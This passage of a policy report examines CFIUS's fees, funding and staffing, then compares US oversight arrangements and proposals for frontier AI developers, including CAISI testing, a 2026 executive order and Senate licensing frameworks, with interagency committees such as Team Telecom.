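With 234 agreements, that means about 117 reviews a year. The Committee ended 23 agreements in 2025, compared with 25 in 2024, so terminations did not rise in the first year of the new procedures. More terminations may follow, because the America First Investment Policy criticized open-ended agreements and called for conditions that companies can complete within a set period. Costello told MLex that the administration wants companies to come forward about "zombie" agreements, which no longer serve a purpose.

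The recommendation on penalties has taken longer. By April 2025 the Treasury had drafted procedures and asked the other members for initial comments, but it needed their consensus to adopt them. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter sent to the Treasury that August, still listed the recommendation among 32 that deserved the Secretary's personal attention. The next letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), reported in June that the Treasury had since carried out four of the 32, but didn't name them. The penalty recommendation may be one of them, because the letter no longer highlighted foreign investment as an area of concern.

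## How is the Committee paid for, and has its staff kept pace?

The Committee is short of monitors partly because it has no payroll of its own. Defense hires and pays the officers who monitor its agreements, and Energy does the same for the small team that handles its cases. Each department asks Congress for this money in its budget, where the Committee's work competes with the department's other work. If Energy needs another analyst, its officials have to win the funding within the department, and the Treasury has no say in the hire even though it depends on the analyst's work.

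FIRRMA left this arrangement in place and added a shared account, the CFIUS Fund, which companies' filing fees now almost entirely finance.

### Separate budgets and a shared fund

Soon after FIRRMA passed, the members asked Congress separately for money to cover the extra work. The State Department asked for an additional $2.2 million and the Trade Representative $1.1 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Committee on Foreign Investment May Not Be Able to Handle Its Exploding Caseload*. The requests totaled $39.3 million, including $20 million for the Fund but nothing for Homeland Security or the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

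*H. R. 5515*, the defense bill that contained FIRRMA, authorized $20 million a year for the Fund for fiscal years 2019 through 2023. (A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the year in which it ends.) An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later. Congress has kept financing the Fund since this one expired, and provided $21 million for fiscal year 2026.

The Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, its request for fiscal year 2027, describes how the Fund works. Congress appropriates the $21 million up front. Each dollar companies pay in fees reduces the amount that comes from general taxes by a dollar, so taxpayers contribute nothing if fees reach $21 million. The chair can transfer money from the Fund to the Treasury's accounts or to any other member, after notifying the appropriations committees.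 Unspent money stays in the Fund for later years.

Higher fee receipts, up to $21 million, therefore save taxpayers money but don't give the Committee more to spend. Congress also barred the Committee from collecting more in fees than it costs to administer Section 721. The chair can spend the fees only "to the extent and in the amounts provided in advance in appropriations Acts", so the Fund can't operate without a spending law.

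### What a company pays

The Treasury began charging fees on May 1, 2020, but only for full notices. Declarations are free, and so are reviews that a member agency starts itself. If the Committee responds to a declaration by asking for a notice, the companies pay the fee for that notice.

Congress capped the fee at 1 percent of the deal's value or $300,000, whichever is less, and allowed the $300,000 limit to rise with inflation. The top fee in CFIUS's *Final Rule Establishing Filing Fees* is still $300,000. The last column below shows the highest rate anyone in each tier pays, which is the fee as a share of the smallest deal in that tier.

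| Value of the deal | Fee | Highest rate in the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $500,000 to under $5 million | $750 | 0.15% |
| $5 million to under $50 million | $7,500 | 0.15% |
| $50 million to under $250 million | $75,000 | 0.15% |
| $250 million to under $750 million | $150,000 | 0.06% |
| $750 million or more | $300,000 | 0.04% |

If the French manufacturer pays $60 million for the American maker of navigation instruments, its fee is $75,000, or 0.125 percent of the price. At $45 million the fee would be $7,500, because it jumps tenfold at $50 million. An investor who buys a small software company for $2 million owes $750, or about 0.04 percent. Under the schedule, the fee for Nippon Steel's $14.1 billion purchase of U.S. Steel would be $300,000, or about 0.002 percent.

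The 1 percent limit has no effect at present, since nobody pays more than 0.15 percent. The $300,000 limit matters more, because a fee of 0.15 percent would reach it on a $200 million deal. The largest buyers therefore pay a lower rate than many small ones.

In its proposed rule, *Filing Fees for Notices of Certain Investments in the United States* (2020), the Treasury considered charging every notice the same amount, or a fixed or variable percentage of the deal's value. It preferred tiered fees because companies must pay before the Treasury accepts a notice, and they can usually tell which tier a deal will fall in before the final price is settled. It also wanted fees too low to discourage anyone from filing. Most filings are voluntary, so a company that thinks a notice costs too much may not file, and the Committee then has to find the deal itself. The Treasury expected the fees to recover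 only part of the Committee's costs.

The Treasury Department proposed to base the fee on a deal's worldwide value, even if only part of the target is in the United States. A buyer of a $900 million German group with an American subsidiary worth $20 million would pay $300,000. If the American part were worth less than $5 million, the buyer would pay only $750. The Treasury's staff can waive a fee in extraordinary circumstances related to national security.

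Companies that withdraw a notice and refile it normally don't pay again. The Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet for Interim Rule on CFIUS Filing Fees* lists exceptions for when the deal has changed materially or the first filing contained a material error or omission. Under this rule, Nippon Steel's three filings would ordinarily have brought in one fee.

Refilings are a large part of the Committee's work. From 2021 to 2023 they exceeded their previous high, set from 2016 to 2018, when Chinese investment was at its peak. Brian Reissaus, who was the Committee's senior career official from 2018 through 2023 and now advises Freshfields, gave this account at a July 2025 hearing on *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025). He inferred that delays over mitigation increasingly affected investors from allied countries. Refiled cases take the most staff time but bring the Fund no more money than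 a similar deal that clears in 45 days.

### What the fees bring in

The Committee collected about $20 million in fees in fiscal year 2025, according to the budget that the White House (2026) sent to Congress. That is roughly a third of the $62.1 million it would have collected if each of the 207 notices from 2025 had come with the maximum fee. The comparison is loose because the notices are counted by calendar year, which shares only nine months with the fiscal year.

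The ceiling is also too high. Companies refiled 51 of the notices they withdrew, and normally paid nothing for the second filing. Excluding those second filings lowers the ceiling to about $46.8 million. It falls further because the 1 percent limit keeps the fee below $300,000 on any deal worth less than $30 million. Across the remaining 156 notices, $20 million would average about $128,000 each, which is between the fees in the fourth and fifth tiers.

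The Committee could charge higher fees without breaking the rule against collecting more than it costs to run. The Treasury alone has about $41 million for its Committee work in fiscal year 2026, and Defense had a budget of $24.5 million for its own in 2023. Together these exceed $62.1 million, without counting the other seven voting members. Receipts are low because most buyers' deals are too small for the top fee and because the Treasury chose a schedule that wouldn't deter filings.

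Even so, the fees have brought in more than the $10 million a year that the Treasury first projected, according to the Heritage Foundation. *Department of the Treasury*, a set of budget tables from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, shows receipts of about $20 million in fiscal year 2024.

Fiscal year 2026 looks weaker. By July 28, 2026, when OMB (2026) approved the latest plan for spending the Fund, the Treasury had recorded $13.1 million in fees and expected another $7.9 million by September 30. To reach that, companies would have to pay 60 percent as much in about two months as they had paid in the previous ten. At the pace up to July, the year's total would be nearer $16 million. The year had started slowly. OpenOMB's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States Fund* shows the July plan beside the previous one, from March, when only $5.5 million had been collected.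 Funding lapses, which delayed the Committee in accepting new filings, may be part of the reason.

The growing use of short-form declarations may also reduce fee income. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that companies used declarations more in 2025. Notices, the only filings that carry a fee, have fallen by 28 percent since 2022. A declaration takes staff time but brings in no fee unless the Committee asks for a notice afterwards.

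### Who gets the money

The Treasury has received most of the Fund's money. The table gives the sums in the Treasury Department's 2027 budget request.

| Fiscal year | To the Treasury | To all other members | Treasury staff paid from the Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15.0 million | $1.1 million | 0 |
| 2022 | $17.0 million | $0.7 million | 34 |
| 2023 | $16.0 million | $1.2 million | 30 |
| 2024 | $16.0 million | $1.8 million | 54 |
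| 2025 | $21.6 million | $3.7 million | 69 |

Over the five years the other members received $8.5 million of $94.2 million, or 9 percent. The Treasury has some claim to a large share, since it co-leads every case and runs the case management system that all the members use. But the fees aren't divided according to the work each member does on a particular deal. If the Dutch electronics group paid $300 million for the Colorado maker of radiation-hardened chips, its $150,000 fee would go into the Fund. Defense and Energy, whose specialists would work out how long it takes to replace a chip supplier, would get nothing for that case unless the chair made a transfer.

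The other members have also received less than the plans allowed. The Treasury's budget for fiscal year 2025 set aside $5 million for them, and in June 2025 OMB (2025) approved transfers of up to $7.4 million, but they received $3.7 million. The Treasury had planned to take $16 million for itself and took $21.6 million.

The Fund also had $21.2 million left over when fiscal year 2025 began and $17.6 million when it ended, most of a year's fees. This is odd for a committee whose members have complained for years that they lack staff. One likely reason is that transfers suit one-off costs better than salaries. They are meant for "emerging needs", and the Treasury's main example is connecting the other members' computers to its case management system. If Energy used a transfer to hire a physicist, it would need another transfer the next year or have to find the salary in its own budget. The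 Treasury has less of this uncertainty because its own Secretary decides on the transfers, and it has put dozens of people on the Fund's payroll. Its budget tables list no Fund-paid staff at any other member.

### When the government shuts down

The fees gave the Committee little protection when Congress let federal funding lapse. The lapses forced it to pause its deadlines on open cases for more than 120 days in total and delayed it in accepting new ones, according to CFIUS's annual report on 2025. Section 721 suspends the Committee's deadlines during a lapse, so a company with a 45-day review under way could not know when the review would end.

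The Fund held $17.6 million on October 1, 2025, the first day of the fiscal year in which these lapses began. The Treasury might have been able to use that balance to keep paying some of its own staff. But every voting member has to review each notice, and the analysts at Defense, Justice and Commerce are paid mostly from annual appropriations. A case can't clear while the staff of half the agencies that must agree to it are furloughed. New fees couldn't have helped, because the chair may spend them only as a spending law allows.

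An agency funded entirely by fees, with standing permission to spend them, could have kept working through the shutdown. Congress gave the Committee neither, and kept annual control over its money. In return, the general fund covers any shortfall in fees. The Committee is therefore better protected against a drop in foreign investment than against a dispute over the federal budget.

CFIUS reported that its members were ready for the backlog when funding returned. In 2025 it cleared 67 percent of deals in the first period, not counting the suspended days. Leaving those days out is fair when measuring how efficiently the staff worked, but buyers still had to wait through them to close a deal.

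### Staff before and after 2018

Before FIRRMA, the number of cases grew much faster than the number of people handling them. GAO collected the figures for its 2018 study.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 111 | 114 | 97 | 147 | 143 | 172 |
| Staff assigned, all members | 82 | 82 | 79 | 85 | 83 | 91 |

Cases rose by 55 percent and staff by 11 percent, so cases per person went from about 1.4 to 1.9. The workload was heavier than this ratio implies, because each notice went to every voting member, and the same people often monitored agreements and looked for deals that nobody had filed. Officials also told GAO that cases had become more complex, with newer technology and more complicated ownership.

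The agencies included in the total differed widely. In 2016, the Department of Energy had nearly ten cases to co-lead for each of its four staff members, and it reviewed another 133 without leading them.

The agencies responded by putting cases with deadlines first. They reviewed every deal that companies filed, but did less of their other work, such as searching for unfiled deals. That search has no deadline, and if it misses a deal, nobody may ever find out. A shortage of staff can therefore weaken the Committee's protection of national security without visibly slowing its reviews.

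Congress used GAO's numbers in the findings at the start of FIRRMA. It declared that members must be able to hire qualified people promptly, and that the government should process their security clearances "as a high priority". Congress also let the heads of member agencies appoint people directly to Committee jobs, without the usual ranking of applicants, if the job's main purpose is to administer Section 721. This shortens the hiring competition but not the background check, and until analysts are cleared to read the classified threat analysis, they can do only part of the job.

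Growth since then has been clearest at the Treasury. Its Committee work occupied 114 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2024 and 123 in 2025. (A full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year, or two working half time.) In its *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal year 2026, the Treasury had planned for a cut to 109 in 2025, which didn't happen. Congress has since provided enough money for 138 in fiscal year 2026, and the Treasury asked for the same number for 2027. These figures cover case officers, lawyers and other staff who work on the Committee's business, so they are the nearest published equivalent to a staff count for the Office of Investment Security.

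The Treasury alone now has more people on Committee work than all the members together had in 2016, although GAO and the Treasury counted them differently. The Treasury's funding for this work has grown more slowly. Its general appropriations for the Committee rose from $21.2 million in fiscal year 2024 to $25.3 million in 2026, while its planned share of the Fund stayed at $16 million, for a total of about $41 million in 2026. Its request for 2027 adds only $202,000, for a pay raise and overhead.

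The workload has grown too. The Committee received 172 notices in 2016 and 440 filings in 2022, according to the Treasury Department, and still received 347 filings in 2025. Many of these filings were declarations, which take less work than notices. The members also have far more mitigation agreements to monitor. In its requests, the Treasury also cites "significantly expanded activity" on unfiled deals, though little of that activity ends in a filing. In 2025 the Committee asked for filings in nine such cases, and the companies in two others filed after it contacted them, according to MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*.

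On these numbers, the Treasury's staff has probably kept pace with the filings. The other members are harder to judge because nobody appears to have published a staff total for the whole Committee since 2016. Defense expanded a great deal but still fell well short of its own monitoring goals. A large Treasury staff can't make up for a small one elsewhere, since the Treasury can't give another department's consent. If Energy, for example, has too few people to reach a view by day 45, the case goes to investigation.

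The Treasury's official performance measure would not detect this, because it tracks whether the Committee meets its legal deadlines. The Treasury reports a score of 100 percent for every year from 2021 to 2024. But refiling a case restarts the clock, so an understaffed Committee could meet every deadline while its cases took longer and longer.

The Committee's response times are a better indicator. Under FIRRMA, if it takes more than ten business days on average to comment on draft notices or respond to formal ones, its annual report must explain why, including whether it is short of staff. In 2025 both averages were below six days. That is good evidence that the Treasury's intake staff aren't overwhelmed, but little evidence about the specialists in other departments who handle a case after the Treasury accepts it.

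Congress also ordered a study of whether companies should be able to pay extra for a quicker response to a draft or formal notice when the Committee has too many to answer on time. The Committee responded quickly enough in 2025 that paying extra would have saved companies little time.

### Nobody plans for the whole Committee

GAO has warned twice that the members decide on their staffing separately. The Treasury agreed in 2018 to coordinate their staffing assessments, but in 2024 GAO found that the Committee had not coordinated on the staff needed to monitor mitigation agreements. All five agencies it studied expected to handle more agreements and had added staff over the previous decade, but each had done so on its own.

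The Treasury intended to roughly double its monitoring staff, but it had based that figure on an estimate rather than an assessment of its needs, and it hadn't written down what the extra people were supposed to achieve. GAO pointed out that without stated objectives the Treasury couldn't later tell whether it had hired enough people. If the goal was one site visit a year for each agreement, for example, the Treasury could work out how many officers it needed from the length of a visit, and how that number would change if Defense made some of the visits.

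GAO has since closed its staffing recommendations, but the Treasury still can't make the other member agencies hire staff. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the Treasury says it has "encouraged all member agencies to request the resources needed".

A coordinated plan would be most useful where agencies can substitute for one another. A shortage of monitors at Energy, for example, means extra work for Defense or the Treasury. If each agency plans alone, none budgets for the work it will take on from the others. Monitoring can also take staff away from new cases within an agency, so in FIRRMA Congress told the Committee to find ways of checking compliance that don't do this unnecessarily.

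The President is better placed than the Treasury to fix this, because the White House puts together every department's budget request. FIRRMA directed the President to determine whether the Committee and its members needed more resources and, if so, to ask for them in each year's budget. The Office of Management and Budget observes the Committee's work, so it could compare the members' requests with their caseloads before the requests went to Congress. GAO's 2024 findings suggest that no such comparison had produced a common plan, at least for monitoring.

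Congress had given itself two ways to see the Committee's total spending and staffing. Each member must send the banking and appropriations committees a yearly spending plan that includes its expected staffing for the Committee's work. If the Treasury met FIRRMA's first deadlines, the last of these plans is due around February 2027. The plans arrive separately, so someone in Congress has to add them up.

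The other was the chair's yearly testimony, which had to cover the resources needed "at each of the departments or agencies represented on the Committee". One official therefore had to answer in public for all the members' needs, including those the Treasury doesn't control. The chair or a designee also had to say whether the money was enough for thorough reviews, for monitoring and for finding deals that hadn't been filed. Paul Rosen, then the Assistant Secretary, appeared at one such hearing, *Oversight of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, in the U.S. House. It began in public and then moved to a classified session.

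The requirement expired in August 2025, weeks before the funding lapses began. Chris Pilkerton still testified for the Treasury before a House Financial Services subcommittee on January 14, 2026, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Hearing on China Investment in US*. But no law now requires the Treasury's witness to bring figures for the other eight agencies.

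## Who oversees frontier AI developers in the United States now, and who has proposed a body like CFIUS?

US law does not require a company to get federal approval before releasing an AI model. No federal body has the power over models that Section 721 gives the Committee over foreign purchases. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, deal with several agencies that test models, investigate products or press companies to make commitments. No single department leads these agencies.

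### Voluntary testing at Commerce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests the models of companies that agree to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models before release since 2024, and many of the other leading developers agreed in May 2026 to do the same, according to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). Loesel is an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

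CAISI gets help from other departments on subjects they know better. Commerce and Energy signed a memorandum in 2024, and Energy's national laboratories have worked with CAISI to evaluate chemical and biological risks using classified data. Energy's nuclear weapons agency also evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, described both arrangements in a blog post. These arrangements look a little like a co-lead agency helping the Treasury in a CFIUS review, but neither department can require a company to take part or stop it from releasing a model.

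### The June 2026 executive order

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In early May, as Loesel recounts, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an interagency review of models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of Defense that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would get first access, along with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Companies would in effect need the government's approval to release a model.

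President Trump rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, as the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

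The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) in charge. They must consult several White House officials and Commerce (acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST). The order doesn't mention CAISI. It names no chair among the three departments and has no rule for settling disagreements between them.

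The three departments must together develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.

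The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, so the order leaves biological, chemical and nuclear risks to CAISI's agreements and the companies' own safeguards.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA for both helping to set the standard and deciding which models meet it, when nobody outside the agency has the access to catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared agencies keep the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers take no money from the developers they would assess but depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

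Outsiders can't judge how the framework works because the administration finalized it in August but didn't publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

### Pressure without a licensing law

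Within two weeks of signing the order, the administration went beyond voluntary testing and barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model (Brennan Center, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold. Commerce acted under export control law, although the June order only requires the other departments to consult it.

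Under that law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, this rule fits a chatbot poorly. A foreign user might one day get a dangerous answer, but the model hasn't produced it yet, and Commerce has said that such potential access isn't a release. Commerce could in principle have put the model on its control list instead. But the category that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was part of a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

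On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

In 1983, before the President had the power to block foreign purchases, the Defense Department stopped one by classifying a steelmaker's metals. Export controls served much the same purpose against Fable 5. Both improvised methods worked, but neither gave the company involved a deadline or a settled standard to meet.

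Two think tanks with different politics have concluded that the new arrangement is in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument in June, citing the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) followed in August. Both think tanks are right about the effect on those two releases. But a company can apply for a license, and the courts can check whether an agency followed the law in refusing it. OpenAI agreed to a request, which leaves much less for a court to review.

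### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House also relies on promises. On September 29 the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the result as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The President planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

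Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, though his office has no vote on CFIUS. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring. None of the four comes from the Treasury or Commerce. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff.

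In December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the commitments remain voluntary. A company that misses a date would embarrass itself but break no law, whereas one that ignores a CFIUS mitigation agreement can be fined as much as the value of the deal.

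### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has firmer legal authority, though for a different job. Its consumer-protection inquiries into AI companies rest on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can also study whole industries. A company that advertised a safeguard it didn't have could face an FTC lawsuit. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought the agency might use these powers to track AI development but was unlikely to use them for licensing. An inquiry usually starts after a product is on the market and concerns the people who use it. The FTC would have difficulty using the same law against a developer that sold a dangerous model but described it honestly.

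### Why the existing Committee can't do the job

Bullock and colleagues also examined CFIUS when they surveyed, for the Institute for Law & AI, the laws that the government might use without new legislation. They judged that CFIUS was unlikely to oversee AI directly, though it could help. They concluded that existing law as a whole could not support a complete system of tracking and licensing.

CFIUS can act only when there is a foreign investor and a transaction. Suppose an American company with American owners trains a model that can break into the control systems of power plants, and plans to offer it to the public. There is no transaction, so CFIUS has nothing to review and the President has nothing to prohibit under Section 721. CFIUS also could not review a Chinese company's decision to post a model online for Americans to download, because the company would not be investing in an American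 business.

If a foreign government's fund bought a stake in an American AI developer and received a board seat, the Committee could review the deal and might require the company to keep its model weights and technical plans from the investor. But such conditions have to address a risk that the deal creates, so the Committee couldn't use the fund's stake as a reason to decide whether the company may sell the model to anyone else.

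Once the Committee clears the fund's stake, the deal normally has safe harbor. If the company trained a far more dangerous model two years later, the Committee could not reopen the case for that reason.

Another part of the Defense Production Act, the law that contains Section 721, came closer to covering domestic developers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act's power to collect information to require companies to report on the training, security and safety tests of their most powerful models. The government could not use that power to hold back a model, and President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in 2025.

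### The 2024 framework and its four possible homes

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a way to fill this gap. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It applied only to future models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four fields.

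A developer would have to notify the overseer before training such a model, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. The developer would also need a license before release, and the evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four threats were sufficient. Licenses could have tiers, so that a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and check who their customers were.

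The senators offered Congress four possible homes for these powers and a reason for each:

- An interagency body on the CFIUS model would use the expertise of different departments and keep them coordinated.
- The Department of Commerce already had NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export control office.
- The Department of Energy had supercomputing expertise, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information.
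- A new agency could deal with risks that don't fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

They used CFIUS as shorthand for shared expertise and left out the arrangements that make the Committee work. They did not say who would chair the interagency body, which departments would belong to it or how it would decide. In all four homes, they wanted specialists on loan from other agencies, along with AI scientists and engineers. The choice of home would therefore have affected who led and who answered to Congress more than who did the technical work.

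In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, but that Congress ended about two weeks later without passing it. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that put an evaluation program in the Department of Energy instead. Neither bill proposed a body modeled on CFIUS.

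### The 2026 proposals

The review that the White House was considering in May came closest to reviving the interagency option. It would have given several agencies early access to models, but by Loesel's account the named participants were security offices. CFIUS also includes departments such as Commerce and State, which have reasons to argue in a company's favor.

Two more plans came out in early June. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). OpenAI published a blueprint the same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, by Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology (Khan, 2026), examines the blueprint line by line and is the source for what follows.

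OpenAI's plan would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and require developers to submit models to it before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would also hire independent auditors each year. Other parts of the government would work on defenses against biological and cyber threats. The plan would write the main elements of three state laws into federal law and override the states.

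Khan mainly objects to the order of these steps. Congress can override state laws in a day, but some of the tests CAISI would run don't exist yet. Nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control, when a system escapes its operators' direction, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. California's law is already in force and has its own penalties, so overriding it too early could leave no working replacement.

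She also points out that the test would bind companies only as far as CAISI's staff could keep up. But companies before CFIUS don't get clearance by default when time runs out. Khan notes that using classified intelligence and weapons expertise to evaluate models would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies that don't yet exist in usable form. This supports having some standing interagency arrangement even if CAISI leads.

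Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published one that called for testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The two developers disagreed about the power to block or reverse a release, which is the power that matters most to a regulator.

CSET's earlier blog post suggested a lighter role for CAISI, which would coordinate shared standards and lead the evaluation of capabilities and risks. CAISI and the NSA would explore ways to protect model weights from theft, the Energy Department's laboratories would continue testing for weapons risks, and Homeland Security would prepare for emergencies. This division of work by expertise is close to how CFIUS assigns co-leads, but it gives nobody authority over a model's release.

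| Plan | Lead | Others involved | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework, interagency option | New body on the CFIUS model | Departments with relevant expertise | License required |
| 2024 framework, other options | Commerce, Energy or a new agency | Specialists on loan from other agencies | License required |
| White House plan reported in May 2026 | Interagency group | NSA, National Cyber Director | Approval required in effect |
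| June 2026 order | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | White House offices and Commerce, as advisers | Up to 30 days' early access, if the developer agrees |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Private auditors | Mandatory test, but no power to block |
| CSET | CAISI as coordinator | NSA, Energy, Homeland Security | None |
| Loesel | CAISI | Existing agency channels | None; testing stays voluntary |

A President could not set up the stronger versions alone. According to Just Security, mandatory approval would need support from an existing statute or a new law, and courts would quickly stop a permit system without one. CFIUS also began with an executive order, and Congress created the power to block deals only later.

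### The case against review before release

Loesel opposes even a narrow approval requirement. Once a developer needs the government's permission to earn revenue, he argues, officials can ask for concessions. This year they might want proof that a model won't help build cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with its policies. His example is China, where companies began registering algorithms with the state in 2022. Officials later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety.

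China's government faced far fewer legal limits on censorship, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast the same thing could happen in the United States. A closer example from CFIUS is the golden share that the U.S. government gained in U.S. Steel when President Trump let Nippon Steel's purchase go ahead. A body that copied the President's exemption from court review of such decisions would strengthen Loesel's argument.

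Stratfor raises a different objection, that limits on release and export could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. The strength of this objection depends on how long a review takes and how far behind the rivals are. A 30-day delay does a developer little harm if its nearest Chinese competitor is months behind, but an open-ended restriction like the one on GPT-5.6 could drive away customers.

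Loesel would have companies keep sharing models with CAISI voluntarily, and he endorses a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that they do so a few weeks before release. The June order is similar on paper, with voluntary access for up to 30 days, but it puts the NSA in the lead. OpenAI still limited its release under pressure less than a month after the President signed the order. Calling the review voluntary did little to remove the leverage that Loesel fears. A statute limiting what reviewers could ask for and how long they could take might do more.

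## Would CFIUS's chair, co-leads and consensus rule suit an overseer of frontier AI?

The four senators' 2024 framework, which AGORA reproduces, left open who should chair an AI overseer modeled on CFIUS and how it should vote. Two other American committees differ from CFIUS in who chairs them and how they resolve disagreements. One advises on telecommunications licenses for companies with foreign owners, and the other settles disputes over export licenses. Neither clears AI models, so applying their experience to AI takes some inference.

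### The telecommunications committee

The Federal Communications Commission decides who gets a telecommunications license. For more than 20 years other agencies advised it on foreign ownership through an informal group called Team Telecom, according to the Justice Department's *Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*. In April 2020 President Trump made the group a formal committee through *Executive Order 13913*. The order makes the Attorney General the chair and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security the other two members. Treasury, Commerce, State and the Trade Representative, which are voting members of CFIUS, only advise this committee.

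The Attorney General has much the same powers over Team Telecom as the Treasury Secretary has over CFIUS. The chair names one or more "Lead Members" for a case and has exclusive authority to act for the committee, but must consult it before any material action. An initial review lasts up to 120 days, starting when the chair decides that the applicant has answered the committee's questions. A secondary assessment can add 90 more. The committee can close a case early if "standard mitigation measures" would deal with the risk, so many cases need not go that far. Members and advisers agree on these measures in advance, which avoids negotiating them separately for each company.

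The members try for consensus first. If their senior officials can't reach it, the department heads decide by majority vote, and the Attorney General breaks a tie. With three members, a tie could arise only if one abstained or the President had added a fourth.

If the members want to refuse or revoke a license, or to impose unusual conditions, the advisers see the analysis and have 21 days to object. An objection starts another round of talks, in which an adviser can submit a competing risk assessment. If the talks fail, the three members vote again, so Commerce can delay a refusal and argue against it but can't prevent it.

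After a split vote of this kind, the chair has seven days to inform the President, and the FCC receives the committee's recommendation at least 15 days after that. The President can step in during that time but doesn't have to decide anything. The FCC makes the final decision, since the committee can only recommend. In CFIUS, by contrast, a deadlocked case goes to the President to decide.

### Export licenses and their appeals

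The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses. President Clinton set up its system for resolving disputes in *Executive Order 12981* (1995), and the bureau's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* contains the current rules.

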